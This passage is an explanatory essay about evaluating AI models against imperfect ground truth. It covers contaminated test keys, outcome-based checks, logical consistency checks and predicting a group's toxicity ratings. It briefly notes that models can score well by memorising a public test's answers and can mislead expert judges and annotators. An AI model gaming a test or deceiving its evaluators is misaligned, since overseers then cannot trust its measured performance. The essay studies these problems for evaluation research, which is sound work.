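Wrong labels in a test's answer key can also show that a model has learned the key. Land found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the test's answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that test.

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites this problem as a reason to abandon a coding test that the company had cleaned up in 2024. Keeping questions private reduces this risk. A model can also mislead expert judges, just as it can mislead annotators.

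### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgments are predictions, so a model and its annotators can both be checked against what later happens. Xu and colleagues trace this kind of comparison to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that a formula could outperform experts even when it was fitted only to their predictions. The formula probably did better because, like a reward model, it was more consistent than the people it learned from.

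Outcomes are strong evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But they can take years to arrive, and some decisions prevent us from observing them. If a judge refuses bail, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial, so we can't tell whether a model that would have released the defendant was right.

### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions can reveal a model's mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking for contradictions in models whose answers people cannot judge directly. The researchers found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. They also found that a model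 acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) defines a check as a logical relation between questions, plus a rule that the forecasts must satisfy whenever that relation holds. For example, the probabilities that a bill will pass and that it won't must add up to 100%. A violation score is zero when the forecasts obey the rule and positive when they don't. One of the scores is based on arbitrage, or guaranteed profit. If a forecaster gave both outcomes a 60% chance, someone could sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1.

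Such checks can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone doesn't show. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. But its answers were consistent on only 60.3% of them when the researchers also asked logically related versions. For example, "if it rained, the road is wet" means the same as "if the road isn't wet, it didn't rain". Letting the model reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%.

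Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested models from two leading families on financial questions. About 60% of their wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same answer every time. Nearly half of the errors would therefore have passed even a strict consistency test. The same problem makes it hard to notice when a model that labels its own training data has learned the wrong pattern.

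### When the target is a group's opinion

The question of what share of a group finds a comment offensive has an answer, even though no expert or later event can establish whether the comment is offensive the way a calculation can establish the tension in a rope. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked when language models predict this share better than people do.

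One study used 120 online comments. At least 50 members of the relevant group (women, men or non-binary people) had rated each comment as toxic or not. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of that group would find the comment toxic, and their estimates were compared with the group's average rating. In the main comparison, single estimates from each of three GPT models had a lower average error than single estimates from people, for every group. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

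Amin and colleagues split the mean squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, V is how much individual estimates vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Increasing the number of people, k, reduces only the error from variation they don't share. A model has a low V, so it has the advantage when k is small. A large group of people can be more accurate than the model if their bias and shared errors are small.

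A model's single estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is a modest result because averages of so few ratings are imprecise. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's verdict can only be 0% or 100%, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's verdicts reduces the error to 0.21 / 5 = 0.042. Always guessing 50% would give a slightly lower error, 0.2² = 0.04, without using the comment at all. Models also beat people who were trying to estimate the percentage, which is a more meaningful result.

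That advantage has limits. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People were also significantly better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's views of a particular comment would differ. Reasoning before answering often made models less accurate, because they shifted from estimating what people thought toward applying a definition of toxicity.

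Testing how well a model predicts the average annotation can also amount to measuring conformity. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* examines a dataset of Reddit comments that annotators had tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each chose a different set of emotions. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two of them had chosen, so its official answer was "approval", which only two of the five had chosen.

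A language model trained on these official answers predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. But as Kucharski points out, the model had at best learned the rule for combining the annotators' answers. It had not necessarily become better at recognizing what a writer felt, and it initially did poorly on other emotion datasets. An annotator who read "gratitude" in the comment may have understood the writer better than the two who chose "approval".

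The objection doesn't undermine Amin and colleagues' measurements, because they set out to predict a group's average and say that this leaves out disagreement within the group. But it limits what "outperforming" means here. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a woman in the other 30% is not mistaken about her own view, and a model that predicts the majority's view has not shown better judgment than she has. Amin and colleagues also warn that relying on a model with a stable bias could make its distorted picture of a group the standard one. They argue that a group's members may need to take part in decisions that affect the group, even when a model predicts their average more accurately.

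Kucharski suggests being explicit about what the model should predict, which could be one expert's judgment, the result of a particular voting rule, or the full range of people's answers. Each choice requires a different test. Researchers can test a model that predicts the full range by comparing its predictions with the answers of people whose annotations it wasn't trained on, including how often those people disagree.
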